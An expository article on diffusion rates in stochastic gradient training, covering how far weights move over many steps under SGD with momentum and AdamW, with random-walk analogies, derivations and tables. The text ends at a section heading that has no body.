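# Diffusion rates: measuring how far weights move over many steps of stochastic gradient training

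## Background: noisy gradients, momentum and random walks

Training a neural network means changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in many small steps that lower a loss, a score of how badly the network does on its examples. A diffusion rate measures how fast the weights move over many such steps. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) named this quantity in *Rotational Equilibrium*. The length of a single step is a poor guide to the diffusion rate, because two training runs can take steps of equal length and, after a thousand steps, the weights in one may be several times farther from their starting point than the weights in the other.

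A thousand steps of length one cover a distance of 1,000 if they all point the same way, but typically only about 32 if each step's direction is random. Real training matches neither case exactly. How far the weights move depends a good deal on the noise in the gradients and on how long the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) keeps using old gradients.

### Signal and noise in the gradient

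The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the optimizer steps against it. Averaging over the whole training set gives the full gradient, but that is expensive to compute at every step. The training program therefore draws a small random batch of B examples and averages over those alone. The result is the minibatch gradient, and it misses the full gradient by an error, the gradient noise:

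minibatch gradient = full gradient + gradient noise

Random drawing gives every example the same chance of entering the batch, so the average gradient over all possible batches equals the full gradient, and the noise has mean zero. Suppose a model has one weight and the training set has four examples, with gradients 3, 1, 1 and −1. The full gradient is their mean, 1. The six possible batches of two have gradients 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the errors are +1, +1, 0, 0, −1 and −1, which sum to zero.

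The noise has mean zero, but the mean of the minibatch gradient is the full gradient, which is zero only where the loss is flat. Kosson and colleagues assume that the noise is so much larger than the full gradient that they can neglect the full gradient. Whether this is reasonable depends on the batch size B. The average squared length of the noise is proportional to 1/B, and at the critical batch size the noise and the full gradient are about equally large. Well below that size, the noise is much larger than the full gradient, and the path of the weights looks locally like a random walk. Kosson and colleagues note that the critical batch size is often large in practice, which supports their assumption, but it may not be large in a particular run.

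### Momentum and AdamW

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in its plainest form multiplies the minibatch gradient g by a small learning rate η and subtracts the product from the weights w. The version with momentum steps along a running sum m of past gradients instead:

m ← βm + g

w ← w − ηm

At every step, the optimizer multiplies its running sum of past gradients by β, adds the new gradient, and moves the weights by η times the result. With β = 0.9, the value Kosson and colleagues used for SGD, a gradient contributes at full strength to its first step, at 90% to the next, and at about 35% ten steps later. Consecutive steps are therefore made mostly from the same gradients, so they point in similar directions even when those gradients are unrelated.

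Some papers multiply g by 1 − β before adding it, which makes m an average instead of a sum. At β = 0.9, this makes every step ten times shorter for the same η, so learning rates from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

AdamW uses the averaging convention. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived it from an older optimizer, Adam. In the form that the software library PyTorch implements, and that Kosson and colleagues analyse, it reads:

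m ← βm + (1 − β)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

The first line is momentum again. The second keeps a running average, with memory β₂, of each weight's squared gradient. The third divides each weight's momentum by the square root of that average, so that consistently large gradients do not produce consistently large steps. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for the early steps. Because m and v start at zero, they are too small at first, so after t steps the optimizer divides m by 1 − βᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The last term, −ηλw, is weight decay.

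Loshchilov and Hutter list default values of η = 0.001, β = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With these values, the first step gives m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g². The corrections restore these to g and g², so the ratio is +1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by almost exactly 0.001 whatever the size of its gradient, unless the gradient is zero or so small that ε matters. Later the ratio is usually smaller than one in size, because gradients of opposite sign cancel in m but their squares do not cancel in v. Even then, multiplying the loss by ten throughout training would hardly change the gradient part of an AdamW step, but would make SGD's ten times as long.

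### Weight decay and scale invariance

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero by the same small fraction at each step. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ before the gradient part of the step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical for training language models. With η = 0.001, the factor is 0.9999, and 10,000 steps of decay with no opposing gradients would shrink the weights to about 37% of their original length.

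The older way to get a similar effect, L2 regularization, adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights to the loss. The term λw then joins the gradient and goes wherever the gradient goes. For plain SGD, Loshchilov and Hutter show, the two methods take identical steps once λ is rescaled by the learning rate. In Adam they come apart, since λw now passes through the division by √v, and weights with large past gradients decay less than the others. AdamW "decouples" the decay by keeping λw out of both m and v. On image classification tasks Loshchilov and Hutter report that this cut test error by 15% in relative terms. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) calls the decoupled form the standard for modern optimizers and applies it to SGD with momentum as well. (In Loshchilov and Hutter's own algorithm the decay term does not contain the base learning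 rate, so a value of λ from their paper means something different from the same value in PyTorch.)

Decoupling also makes movement easier to measure, because each step splits into a gradient part and a decay part. The update size is the root-mean-square length of the gradient part alone.

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale a neuron's output to a standard mean and spread. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by any positive number therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and such weights are called scale-invariant. Only their direction affects what the network computes, so their gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector.

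Weight decay alone shortens a weight vector without turning it. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) points out that decay still affects how fast the vector turns. This is because decay limits how long the vector grows, and an update of a given size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one.

### The random walk

Random motion is usually introduced with a walker on a line who flips a coin before each step. In *The One-Dimensional Random Walk*, Fowler has the walker move one unit forward on heads and one unit back on tails. The average final position is the starting point because both directions are equally likely, but this average doesn't measure how far from the start a walk typically ends. The root-mean-square distance does. It is the square root of the average squared final distance over many walks, and it equals √n after n steps.

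A walk of two paces has four possible sequences of flips. Two heads or two tails end at distance 2, and the two mixed sequences end back at the start. The squared distances are 4, 4, 0 and 0, so their average is 2 and the root-mean-square distance is √2. This distance is 10 after 100 paces and 100 after 10,000 paces, so taking a hundred times as many paces increases it only tenfold. Individual walks vary widely around these figures. Fowler puts the chance of finishing a 100-pace walk within ten units of the start at more than 70%, and the chance of finishing more than twenty units away at well below 5%.

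The University of Texas physics notes *Random Walk* give the mean squared distance as the number of steps times the square of the step length. Doubling the step length therefore doubles the typical distance, which would otherwise take four times as many steps. Distance still grows as the square root of the number of steps when the space has one axis per weight, because the squared displacements along the axes add up.

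A second walker flips the coin only once every ten paces and keeps going in the same direction between flips. A thousand one-unit paces then contain 100 flips, each worth ten units, so the typical distance is 10 × √100 = 100 units. The first walker, who flips at every pace, typically gets about 32 units away in the same number of paces. Momentum has a similar effect on a network's weights, except that the influence of an old gradient fades gradually, while the second walker drops each flip after exactly ten paces.

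### From Brownian motion to network weights

Brownian motion is the constant jittering of a tiny particle in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown studied it in 1827 in granules from pollen, about five thousandths of a millimetre long, and at first suspected that they were alive. According to Fowler, in *Brownian Motion*, he then found the same motion in powdered window glass and in dust from a stone of the Sphinx. The particle moves because the fluid's molecules hit it from all sides, but never quite evenly. In 1908 the physicist Paul Langevin used the forces on a single particle to derive that its average squared displacement grows in proportion to time, as it does for the walker with the coin.

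Experimenters could not learn much from the particle's speed at any one instant. Fowler puts the number of collisions at around 10²⁰ per second, and their changing imbalance alters the velocity long before anyone can record it. Experimenters could instead measure displacement over a longer interval. The diffusion rate similarly describes long-run movement, although the length of one optimizer step, unlike the instantaneous speed of a pollen granule, is easy to measure.

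Researchers described learning as a kind of diffusion well before modern deep learning. In *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* (1992), Leen and Moody considered an ensemble of networks, all learning by the same rule from randomly drawn examples, and asked how the probability of finding a network at given weights changes over time. For small steps, two quantities determine this change: a drift vector, which is the average update at a given point, and a diffusion matrix, which is built from averages of products of the updates to pairs of weights. Leen and Moody credit others with related equations from 1988 and 1990. Orr and Leen (1992) used the approach in the second part of the work, which has the same title, to predict how long noise takes to carry the weights from the neighbourhood of one optimum to that of another.

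Leen and Moody found the behaviour similar to physical diffusion, but with "significant differences". The main difference is that the strength of the diffusion can depend strongly on the current values of the weights. In their example of a simple linear filter, the random spreading grows with distance from the best weights, and extreme values occur more often than in a normal distribution. A random walk with a fixed step length omits these effects and the drift.

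The term "diffusion rate" is much newer and comes from an appendix to a paper by Kosson and colleagues on how weight decay affects the speed at which the weight vectors of individual neurons turn. Most of their analysis concerns the size of single updates. In their random-walk model of AdamW, however, a higher β makes each update smaller and also makes successive updates more alike, so comparing update sizes between optimizers with different momentum may be misleading about which one moves the weights faster over many steps. They therefore proposed a second measure, the root-mean-square length of the total change that one minibatch gradient contributes to the weights over all steps, and named it after what they call a "loose analogy" with random walks such as Brownian motion.

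Multiplying a diffusion rate by √n to get a distance requires three assumptions about these total contributions. One is that they average to zero; otherwise, the weights would drift steadily in some direction. For this assumption, Kosson and colleagues rely on noise dominating the full gradient.

Successive contributions must also be uncorrelated. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), which uses the total contribution in its own model of weight decay, states that with momentum the model holds only when gradients are uncorrelated over time. Momentum correlates the updates but doesn't violate this assumption, because the total contribution already includes a gradient's effect on both current and later updates. The assumption fails if the gradients themselves are positively or negatively correlated across steps.

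Finally, the size of the contributions must stay steady. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) explicitly assumes that minibatch gradients are independent and that their expected length does not change over time. A learning-rate schedule deliberately changes the size of the contributions, since each is proportional to η. Under SGD, a change in gradient length also changes their size. AdamW is less affected because dividing by √v cancels most of such a change once v has adjusted.

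## What the diffusion rate measures and how it differs from step size

To calculate a diffusion rate, take a single minibatch gradient g and follow it through the optimizer on its own.

### One gradient in SGD with momentum

The gradient enters the running sum m at full weight and then fades by a factor of β per step, so it moves the weights by −ηg, then −ηβg, then −ηβ²g, and so on. The total update contribution is the sum of all these pieces:

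u = −ηg(1 + β + β² + …) = −ηg / (1 − β)

At β = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − β) is 10, so nine tenths of a gradient's effect on the weights comes after the first step. The first 10 steps account for 65% of the total effect, and the first 22 for 90%. At β = 0.99, the factor is 100, and reaching 90% takes 230 steps.

The diffusion rate is the root-mean-square length of u over many minibatches. Writing E for an average and ‖g‖ for the length of g, it is

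τ = η/(1 − β) · √(E‖g‖²)

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* calls the total contribution "the sum of the impulse response". In engineering, an impulse response is a system's output over time after one brief input. The sum includes only what passes through the momentum. So u excludes the gradient's effect on later gradients, which are computed at the changed weights, and the slow shrinking of its contribution by weight decay.

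### One gradient in AdamW

AdamW multiplies the gradient by 1 − β on entry and divides by √v on the way out. The first step therefore contributes −η(1 − β)g/√v, the second β times as much, and so on. If v stays the same throughout, the weights (1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) sum to one, and

u = −ηg/√v

Since v is a running average of g², the ratio g²/v averages about 1 for every weight. A vector of C weights then has a mean squared contribution of η²C, and the diffusion rate is

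τ = η√C

This formula doesn't include β or the size of the gradient, so we can calculate the diffusion rate before training starts, whereas for SGD we would first have to measure the gradients. Kosson and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model, in which a typical neuron has 768 incoming weights, with η = 0.0006. The neuron's diffusion rate is 0.0006 × √768, or about 0.017, so a random walk without weight decay would move its weights a distance of about 1.7 over 10,000 steps.

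The derivation depends on v being steady. Kosson and colleagues assume that the distribution of gradients doesn't change over time, so the mean of g²/v is 1 whichever step v comes from. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces √v with the true root-mean-square size of the gradient.

The accuracy of this approximation depends on β₂. For normally distributed gradients, v varies around its mean by about 3% at β₂ = 0.999 but by about 23% at β₂ = 0.95. A single gradient ten times the usual size raises √v by 5% in the first case and by 144% in the second, which shrinks the remaining contributions of every gradient still in the momentum. But a larger β₂ also makes v slower to adjust when gradient sizes change. If all gradients suddenly halve, their total contributions also halve at first, and with β₂ = 0.999 they have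 recovered to only about 69% of their old size after a thousand steps.

### The length of a single step

One SGD step contains the newest gradient at full weight, the one before it at β, the one before that at β², and so on. If the gradients are independent with mean zero, their squared lengths add up on average, for reasons that the next section derives. The mean squared step is then η²E‖g‖² times 1 + β² + β⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − β²), and the update size is

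η√(E‖g‖² / (1 − β²))

For AdamW, the factor 1 − β on each gradient multiplies the squared length by (1 − β)². Dividing by 1 − β² leaves (1 − β)/(1 + β), so the update size is

η√(C(1 − β)/(1 + β))

The diffusion rate adds the powers of β first and then squares, while the update size squares them first and then adds. In both optimizers the diffusion rate divided by the update size is

√((1 + β)/(1 − β))

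In the table, the SGD columns are in units of η times the root-mean-square gradient, and the AdamW columns are in units of η√C.

| β | SGD update size | SGD diffusion rate | AdamW update size | AdamW diffusion rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 10 | 0.229 | 1 | 4.36 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 100 | 0.0709 | 1 | 14.1 |

The ratio also follows from the correlation between steps. Wen and colleagues show that in their idealized AdamW, two updates h steps apart have a correlation of βʰ. Because this correlation is positive, the mean squared distance over a long run is 1 + 2(β + β² + …) times what it would be if the steps were uncorrelated. At β = 0.9 this factor is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, and the ratio is its square root, 4.36.

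Measurements from real training give some support to the formula for AdamW's update size. *Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?* (苏剑林, 2025) reports that after warmup, the root-mean-square update per weight, before multiplication by η, almost always stays between 0.2 and 0.3. This held for models of different sizes, all trained with β = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The formula gives 0.229, and a simulation in which 10,000 weights received 2,000 gradients of pure noise gave 0.225.

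A steady component in the gradient makes the steps longer. *Ada2MS* (2026) derives a step size that ranges from √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) for pure noise up to 1 as the steady part dominates. By 苏剑林's approximate formula, a reading of 0.3 corresponds to a steady part with about 4% of the noise's squared length. A reading of 0.2 is below the pure-noise value, so a steady part cannot explain it. These readings can be used to check the formula for the update size, but they are little evidence of the diffusion rate, because a steady part too weak to lengthen one step noticeably can still move the weights far over many steps.

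### Why smaller steps need not mean slower movement

In AdamW, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 makes each step about 3.2 times shorter but leaves the diffusion rate unchanged, because each gradient still contributes η√C in total, spread over more steps.

Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, derived the same effect for SGD in the averaging convention, assuming normally distributed gradients with a constant mean. Momentum reduces the variance of each step to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its value without momentum. But the variance of the position grows by η²σ² per step with or without momentum, where σ² is the variance of the gradient in each coordinate. The position variances in the two cases differ by an amount that stops growing once the run is much longer than the momentum's memory.

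The formula also applies to AdamW when v is steady. Over 1,000 steps of pure noise without momentum, the path length (the sum of the lengths of all the steps) is 1,000 in units of η√C, and the path typically ends 31.6 from its starting point. If momentum is used and is already at its normal size at the start, the path length is 229 and the distance 31.5 with β = 0.9, and 71 and 30.0 with β = 0.99. Path length thus varies fourteenfold across these cases, while the distance varies by about 5%.

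In a more extreme case, Wang and colleagues let the learning rate shrink towards zero while the noise grows and β approaches 1 at suitable rates. The runs with and without momentum then converge to the same straight line, but the path without momentum becomes infinitely long, while the length of the path with momentum approaches that of the line. Wang and colleagues conclude that how turbulent a training curve looks may be a poor guide to how random the weights' position is.

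The diffusion rate is less useful over short periods. After 100 steps at β = 0.99, the distance is about 6.1, while τ√n gives 10, because many of the gradients have not yet contributed most of their effect. The formula becomes accurate only when n is much larger than 1/(1 − β).

Using the update size in place of the diffusion rate can cause a large error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates the length weight matrices reach under a variant of AdamW when growth from the updates balances shrinkage from weight decay. It uses the noise estimate (1 − β)/(1 + β) per weight for the mean squared update and neglects any correlation between the weights and the next update. With momentum, the two are correlated because the next update resembles the most recent ones, which the weights already contain. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* calculates that this correlation multiplies the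 squared length by (1 + β)/(1 − β) for a related class of optimizers. Under the noise model the same factor applies to AdamW, so at β = 0.9 neglecting the correlation makes the predicted squared length 19 times too small.

### Changing the momentum in SGD

When SGD uses the running-sum convention, the weights diffuse faster as β goes up, because nothing offsets the larger sum. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same learning rate increases the diffusion rate tenfold. The customary rule is to keep η/(1 − β) constant, which keeps the diffusion rate constant and here means dividing η by ten. Keeping the update size constant instead would mean dividing η by only 3.1, and the weights would then diffuse 3.2 times as fast as before. Kosson and colleagues take this custom as a sign that diffusion rates match practice better than update sizes do. AdamW needs no such adjustment, since its momentum already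 includes the factor 1 − β.

They cite two studies for the rule. In *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks*, Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019) used it to adapt an existing recipe for ImageNet, a large image-classification data set, from batches of 256 to batches of 32. They raised β from 0.9 to about 0.987 so that momentum would average over the same number of examples. Besides the usual reduction of η in proportion to batch size, their rule for the running-sum convention multiplies η by the ratio of the new 1 − β to the old, about 0.13. The single ImageNet run reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the standard normalization method. But the experiment compared normalization methods and included no run with a different momentum rule, so it shows at most that the rule did no obvious harm.

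Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD*, tested the rule much more directly. They trained a convolutional network on small images from CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with β set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and compared the training losses at equal values of η/(1 − β). The losses were almost the same when this value was small. Above a threshold, the runs with more momentum reached lower losses, and the advantage grew with batch size. Their framework also explains an earlier finding by Leclerc and Madry, who compared runs at equal η and found that momentum helped at small learning rates but hurt at large ones. In that comparison, a run with β = 0.9 was in effect using a learning rate ten times larger than the run without momentum.

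To explain the threshold, Fu and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images using the full gradient at every step. At η/(1 − β) = 0.01, the loss curves with and without momentum stayed together. At 0.1, they separated when the run without momentum began to oscillate, just as the curvature of the loss along the update direction suddenly jumped. Momentum delayed this jump. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from momentum in small- and medium-batch ImageNet training and in fine-tuning a language model, but with large batches plain SGD could become unstable at high learning rates. They proved that SGD behaves alike with and without momentum when the learning rate is small enough.

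None of this is strong evidence for the random-walk picture. Fu and colleagues derive the rule by treating all recent gradients as roughly equal to the current one, which is almost the opposite of assuming they are independent noise. Both assumptions lead to η/(1 − β) because a gradient's total contribution is the same whether or not the next gradient resembles it. The rule even held in the full-gradient runs, which had no gradient noise to cause diffusion.

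### Effective learning rates

Fu and colleagues call η/(1 − β) the "effective learning rate", and include a further factor when batch sizes differ. It is proportional to SGD's diffusion rate as long as the gradients stay the same size. But doubling the loss function doubles the gradients and the diffusion rate without changing η/(1 − β).

Other authors use the term for different quantities. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) it is η/‖w‖², which accounts for the fact that a longer scale-invariant weight vector has smaller gradients and turns more slowly. Chiley and colleagues use it for √(2ηλ), the typical size of a step relative to the weights once weight decay has brought them to a stable length. *Power Lines* (2025) gives its simplest form as ηλ. All three describe change relative to the length of the weights, as the rotational diffusion rate does.

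Kosson and colleagues avoid the term for the size of individual steps, which they call the "effective update size". They point out that update sizes are easier to measure and control, but that long-term change may be more informative for tuning a training run.

### Movement and learning

A network can have a high diffusion rate while learning slowly or not at all. Wang and colleagues split the expected change in loss after one step of plain SGD into three parts. The full gradient lowers the loss in proportion to η. Gradient noise raises it in proportion to η² wherever the loss curves upwards in the directions of the noise, and the curvature along the full gradient adds another term in η².

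Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss is w²/2. At the minimum, w = 0, the full gradient is zero, but noise makes the minibatch gradient +1 or −1. With η = 0.1, the next step moves the weight to −0.1 or +0.1 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.005. Doubling η doubles the diffusion rate and quadruples the increase in loss, to 0.02.

In longer runs, the loss stops falling when the noise undoes as much progress as the full gradient makes. Wang and colleagues find that this plateau is higher when the learning rate η is larger. The usual remedy is to lower η, which reduces both the loss and the diffusion rate.

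A change in batch size can also affect movement and learning differently. When noise dominates, doubling the batch divides SGD's diffusion rate by about 1.4 but doesn't change how far the full gradient moves the weights per step. With AdamW, doubling the batch leaves the diffusion rate at η√C, but the full gradient moves the weights about 1.4 times as far per step because it is larger relative to √v.

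## Why independent contributions add orthogonally

If we ignore weight decay, the weights move in n steps by roughly the sum of n total update contributions, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The sum is approximate because some gradients from before the first step are still contributing at the start, and the newest gradients have not finished contributing by the end. These effects matter little over many steps.

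The squared length of the sum expands like any other square:

‖u₁ + … + uₙ‖² = (‖u₁‖² + … + ‖uₙ‖²) + 2(u₁·u₂ + u₁·u₃ + … + uₙ₋₁·uₙ)

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive when they point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they oppose each other. The second bracket contains one dot product for every pair of contributions. For a thousand contributions, there are 1,000 squared lengths but 499,500 dot products, so the distance depends heavily on whether the dot products cancel.

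If the contributions are independent and have mean zero, the dot product of two different contributions is zero on average. The dot product multiplies their entries weight by weight and adds up the results, and the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages, which is zero here. The mean squared distance is therefore the sum of the mean squared lengths of the n contributions. Each of these is τ², so the mean squared distance is nτ² and the root-mean-square distance is τ√n.

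Geometrically, this is Pythagoras' theorem. Two perpendicular contributions of length τ are the short sides of a right triangle, and together they move the weights a distance of √2 τ, the hypotenuse. A third contribution of length τ, perpendicular to that hypotenuse, forms a new right triangle with short sides √2 τ and τ, so the distance becomes √3 τ. Schwartz (2019), in *Lecture 2*, uses the same recursion for a drunkard's walk. The displacement so far is one side, the next step is the other, and each step adds its own squared length. The third contribution has to be perpendicular only to the sum of the first two, so the construction works even in two dimensions, where three directions can't all be perpendicular to each other.

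The squared lengths of two contributions add on average if their dot product averages to zero, even if the contributions are never at right angles. For example, two contributions of length 1 give a squared distance of 3 when they point 60° apart and 1 when they point 120° apart. If both angles are equally likely, the average is 2, the same as for a right angle.

### Orthogonal on average and nearly orthogonal every time

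Kosson and colleagues write that contributions from independent, zero-mean gradients "may then add up orthogonally". The derivation only requires the contributions to be orthogonal in expectation, meaning that their dot product averages zero. Any individual pair can be at any angle. For example, two paces of the coin-flipping walker always point in the same or opposite directions and are never perpendicular, but their dot product averages zero, so the walker's typical distance still grows as √n.

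Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we treat one of them as the north pole, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) does, the cosine of its angle to a second random vector of length 1 is that vector's coordinate along the polar axis. The squares of the vector's C coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/C and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√C. For a neuron with 768 incoming weights, this is 0.036, or about two degrees away from a right angle. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) shows that with high probability the angle differs from a right angle by less than √(c log C / C), where c is a constant.

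The closer the contributions are to orthogonal, the more closely a single run follows the average. If all contributions have the same length and every direction is equally likely, the squared distance for C weights has a standard deviation across long runs of about √(2/C) times its mean. For 768 weights that is 5%, or about 2.6% in the distance itself, so a single run is almost enough to see the √n law. For a single weight it is 141%, and individual runs vary as much as those of the coin-flipping walker.

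Real gradient noise is larger in some directions than in others. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* that in linear regression, an uneven spread in the data makes the noise uneven too. If the noise were spread equally over only 10 of the 768 dimensions, the typical cosine would be 0.32 instead of 0.036, and the squared distance would vary by about 45% from run to run. Its average would still be nτ².

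The same geometry affects how training paths look in plots. Researchers often draw them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the path varies most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in the first few of these directions. Plotted along them, the walk is a Lissajous curve, a smooth looping figure that two combined oscillations also trace. With nearly perpendicular contributions, the squared distance between any two points on the path is close to τ² times the number of steps between them, so all such walks have almost the same shape. A smooth curve in a PCA plot is therefore poor evidence that training is moving steadily towards something. (For the two trained models they examined, the variances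 looked like those of a random walk with drift.)

Near-orthogonality alone does not guarantee the √n law. The number of pairs grows as n², while the number of squared lengths grows only as n, so even tiny cosines eventually outweigh the squared lengths if most of them have the same sign.

### Independence is more than the derivation needs

Two contributions are statistically independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities for the other. Independence alone doesn't make them orthogonal. If a walker flips a coin before each step to decide whether to move one pace forward or three, the steps are independent, but the average product of two steps is 4. The average product of two independent steps is zero only if at least one of them has a mean of zero.

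Strict independence is also implausible in real training, because each gradient depends on weights that earlier gradients helped to produce. In Leen and Moody's linear filter, for example, the noise is stronger farther from the best weights, so a large early contribution can make later ones larger.

A weaker condition than independence is enough: given everything that has happened so far, the next contribution must average zero. In SGD, just before the program draws batch j, any earlier contribution uᵢ is a known vector, even if part of it has yet to reach the weights. The next contribution, uⱼ, averages zero over all the batches the program might draw, so its dot product with uᵢ also averages zero. This is true for every possible history, so it is also true on average over all histories. Probability theorists call a sequence that meets this condition a martingale difference sequence.

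Schwartz considers two evenly matched blackjack players who stake one dollar per game. Suppose one player instead stakes $1 on the first game, then $2 after a win or $1 after a loss. After two games, that player's winnings are equally likely to be 3, −1, 0 or −2 dollars, so their mean square is (9 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4 = 3.5. The mean squared stakes are 1 for the first game and (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 for the second, which also add up to 3.5. The mean squares add even though the second stake depends on the first result, because the second game is fair.

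Gradient noise in SGD meets this condition exactly if the program draws each batch independently, because the noise then averages zero at any weights the run reaches. The full gradient does not meet the condition, and whether minibatch gradients as a whole come close has to be measured. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier and found that, soon after the start, the net movements of its weights in consecutive passes through the data formed obtuse angles.

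AdamW needs a further assumption because it divides each gradient by √v, and v includes the square of that same gradient. Kosson and colleagues get a zero mean from symmetry, because positive and negative values are equally likely in their random walk. But noise can average zero without being symmetric, as when a weight's gradient g is +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. If v were only the square of the current gradient, g/√v would be +1 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, with a mean of −0.5, so the weight would drift. At β₂ = 0.999 a single gradient barely changes v, and the mean of the total contribution shrinks to about 0.06% of its root-mean-square size.

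The martingale condition also does not require the contributions to be the same size. The mean squared distance is the sum of their mean squared lengths, and it equals nτ² only when these stay constant. If a schedule halves the learning rate halfway through 10,000 steps, the typical distance is √(5,000 + 5,000/4) ≈ 79 times the initial diffusion rate, compared with 100 times at a constant learning rate.

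### The same rate from the steps

The diffusion rate also follows from the steps themselves, without tracing any gradient through the optimizer. Let s be the update size and ρₖ the autocorrelation of the updates at lag k, so that two updates k steps apart have an average dot product of s²ρₖ. Among n steps there are n − k such pairs, and the mean squared displacement is

s² [n + 2(n − 1)ρ₁ + 2(n − 2)ρ₂ + … + 2ρₙ₋₁]

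Dividing by n gives the squared movement per step. When n is large and the correlations die out quickly enough, this approaches

τ² = s² [1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)]

Kunin and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for SGD with momentum late in training and use it to classify types of movement. If the correlations are zero at every lag, the mean squared displacement grows in proportion to n. If they are all 1, it grows as n², as it does for movement in a straight line. It can grow more slowly than n only if some correlations are negative.

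For pure noise and a momentum of β, ρₖ = βᵏ, because after k more steps the running sum consists of βᵏ times the old running sum plus newer gradients that are orthogonal to it on average. The square bracket then becomes

1 + 2β/(1 − β) = (1 + β)/(1 − β)

Following a single gradient gave the same squared ratio of diffusion rate to update size, so the two routes agree.

Anyone who records the updates of a run can estimate their autocorrelations directly, without assuming that the gradients are independent. Working from the updates also helps when a single gradient has no separate contribution to follow, as with the optimizer Muon. Muon changes the momentum matrix for each weight matrix so that it stretches its inputs equally in all the directions it acts on, which makes the effect of one gradient depend on all the others in the momentum. Wen and colleagues show that with independent, normally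 distributed gradients, Muon's updates have an autocorrelation between 0 and βᵏ at lag k. At β = 0.9, its squared movement per step is therefore between 1 and 19 times its squared update size, whereas AdamW's is 19 times.

Wen and colleagues also include weight decay, which shrinks old steps, so their correlations with new steps affect the length of the weights less. In their result for AdamW, β becomes β(1 − ηλ) in the factor (1 + β)/(1 − β). With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, this lowers the factor only from 19 to 18.98, because a gradient fades from the momentum average long before weight decay has noticeably shrunk its contribution to the weights.

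### Short spans

Over a limited number of steps, the sum with ρₖ = βᵏ has an exact value. The mean squared displacement is

s² [n(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 2β(1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β)²]

The first term is nτ², the random-walk law. The second is a correction that stops growing once n is much larger than 1/(1 − β), roughly the number of steps momentum averages over. At β = 0.9 it levels off at 180 times the squared update size. The correction is large relative to the total after 10 steps and negligible after 1,000. The table gives root-mean-square distances for β = 0.9, in units of the update size.

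| Steps | Straight line | Exact distance | τ√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 41.5 | 43.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 137.2 | 137.8 |

For the first few steps the path is almost straight, so the number of steps times the update size is a good estimate of the distance, while the diffusion rate greatly overstates it. By 30 steps the √n law gives the better estimate, although it is still 20% too high.

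The same formula describes walkers that tend to keep their heading. *Optimal switching between geocentric and egocentric strategies in navigation* applies it to an agent that moves without using outside cues, where β is the average cosine of the angle it turns between steps. A walker that turns about 26° left or right at random after each step has β ≈ 0.9, and on average gets as far as weights with a momentum of 0.9.

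These figures apply once the momentum has built up. An SGD run starts with an empty running sum, so the first step is only 0.44 times the later update size. This reduces the typical distance after 10 steps from 8.5 update sizes to 6.2. After 100 steps the relative difference is small, with a distance of 40.5 instead of 41.5.

For β close to 1, τ√n is too high by about 5% when the span is ten times the momentum's memory, and by about 1% when it is fifty times. These spans are 100 and 500 steps at β = 0.9, and 1,000 and 5,000 steps at β = 0.99. For spans shorter than the memory, the update size is a more useful measure.

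Weight decay also sets an upper limit on the span, even if the gradients are pure noise and the learning rate is constant. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it removes about 10% of a contribution within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.9, the simple √n law is therefore a good approximation from about 100 steps to somewhat over 1,000. At β = 0.99, the law has barely become accurate before weight decay starts to make it less so.

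## Optimizers that fix the length of each step

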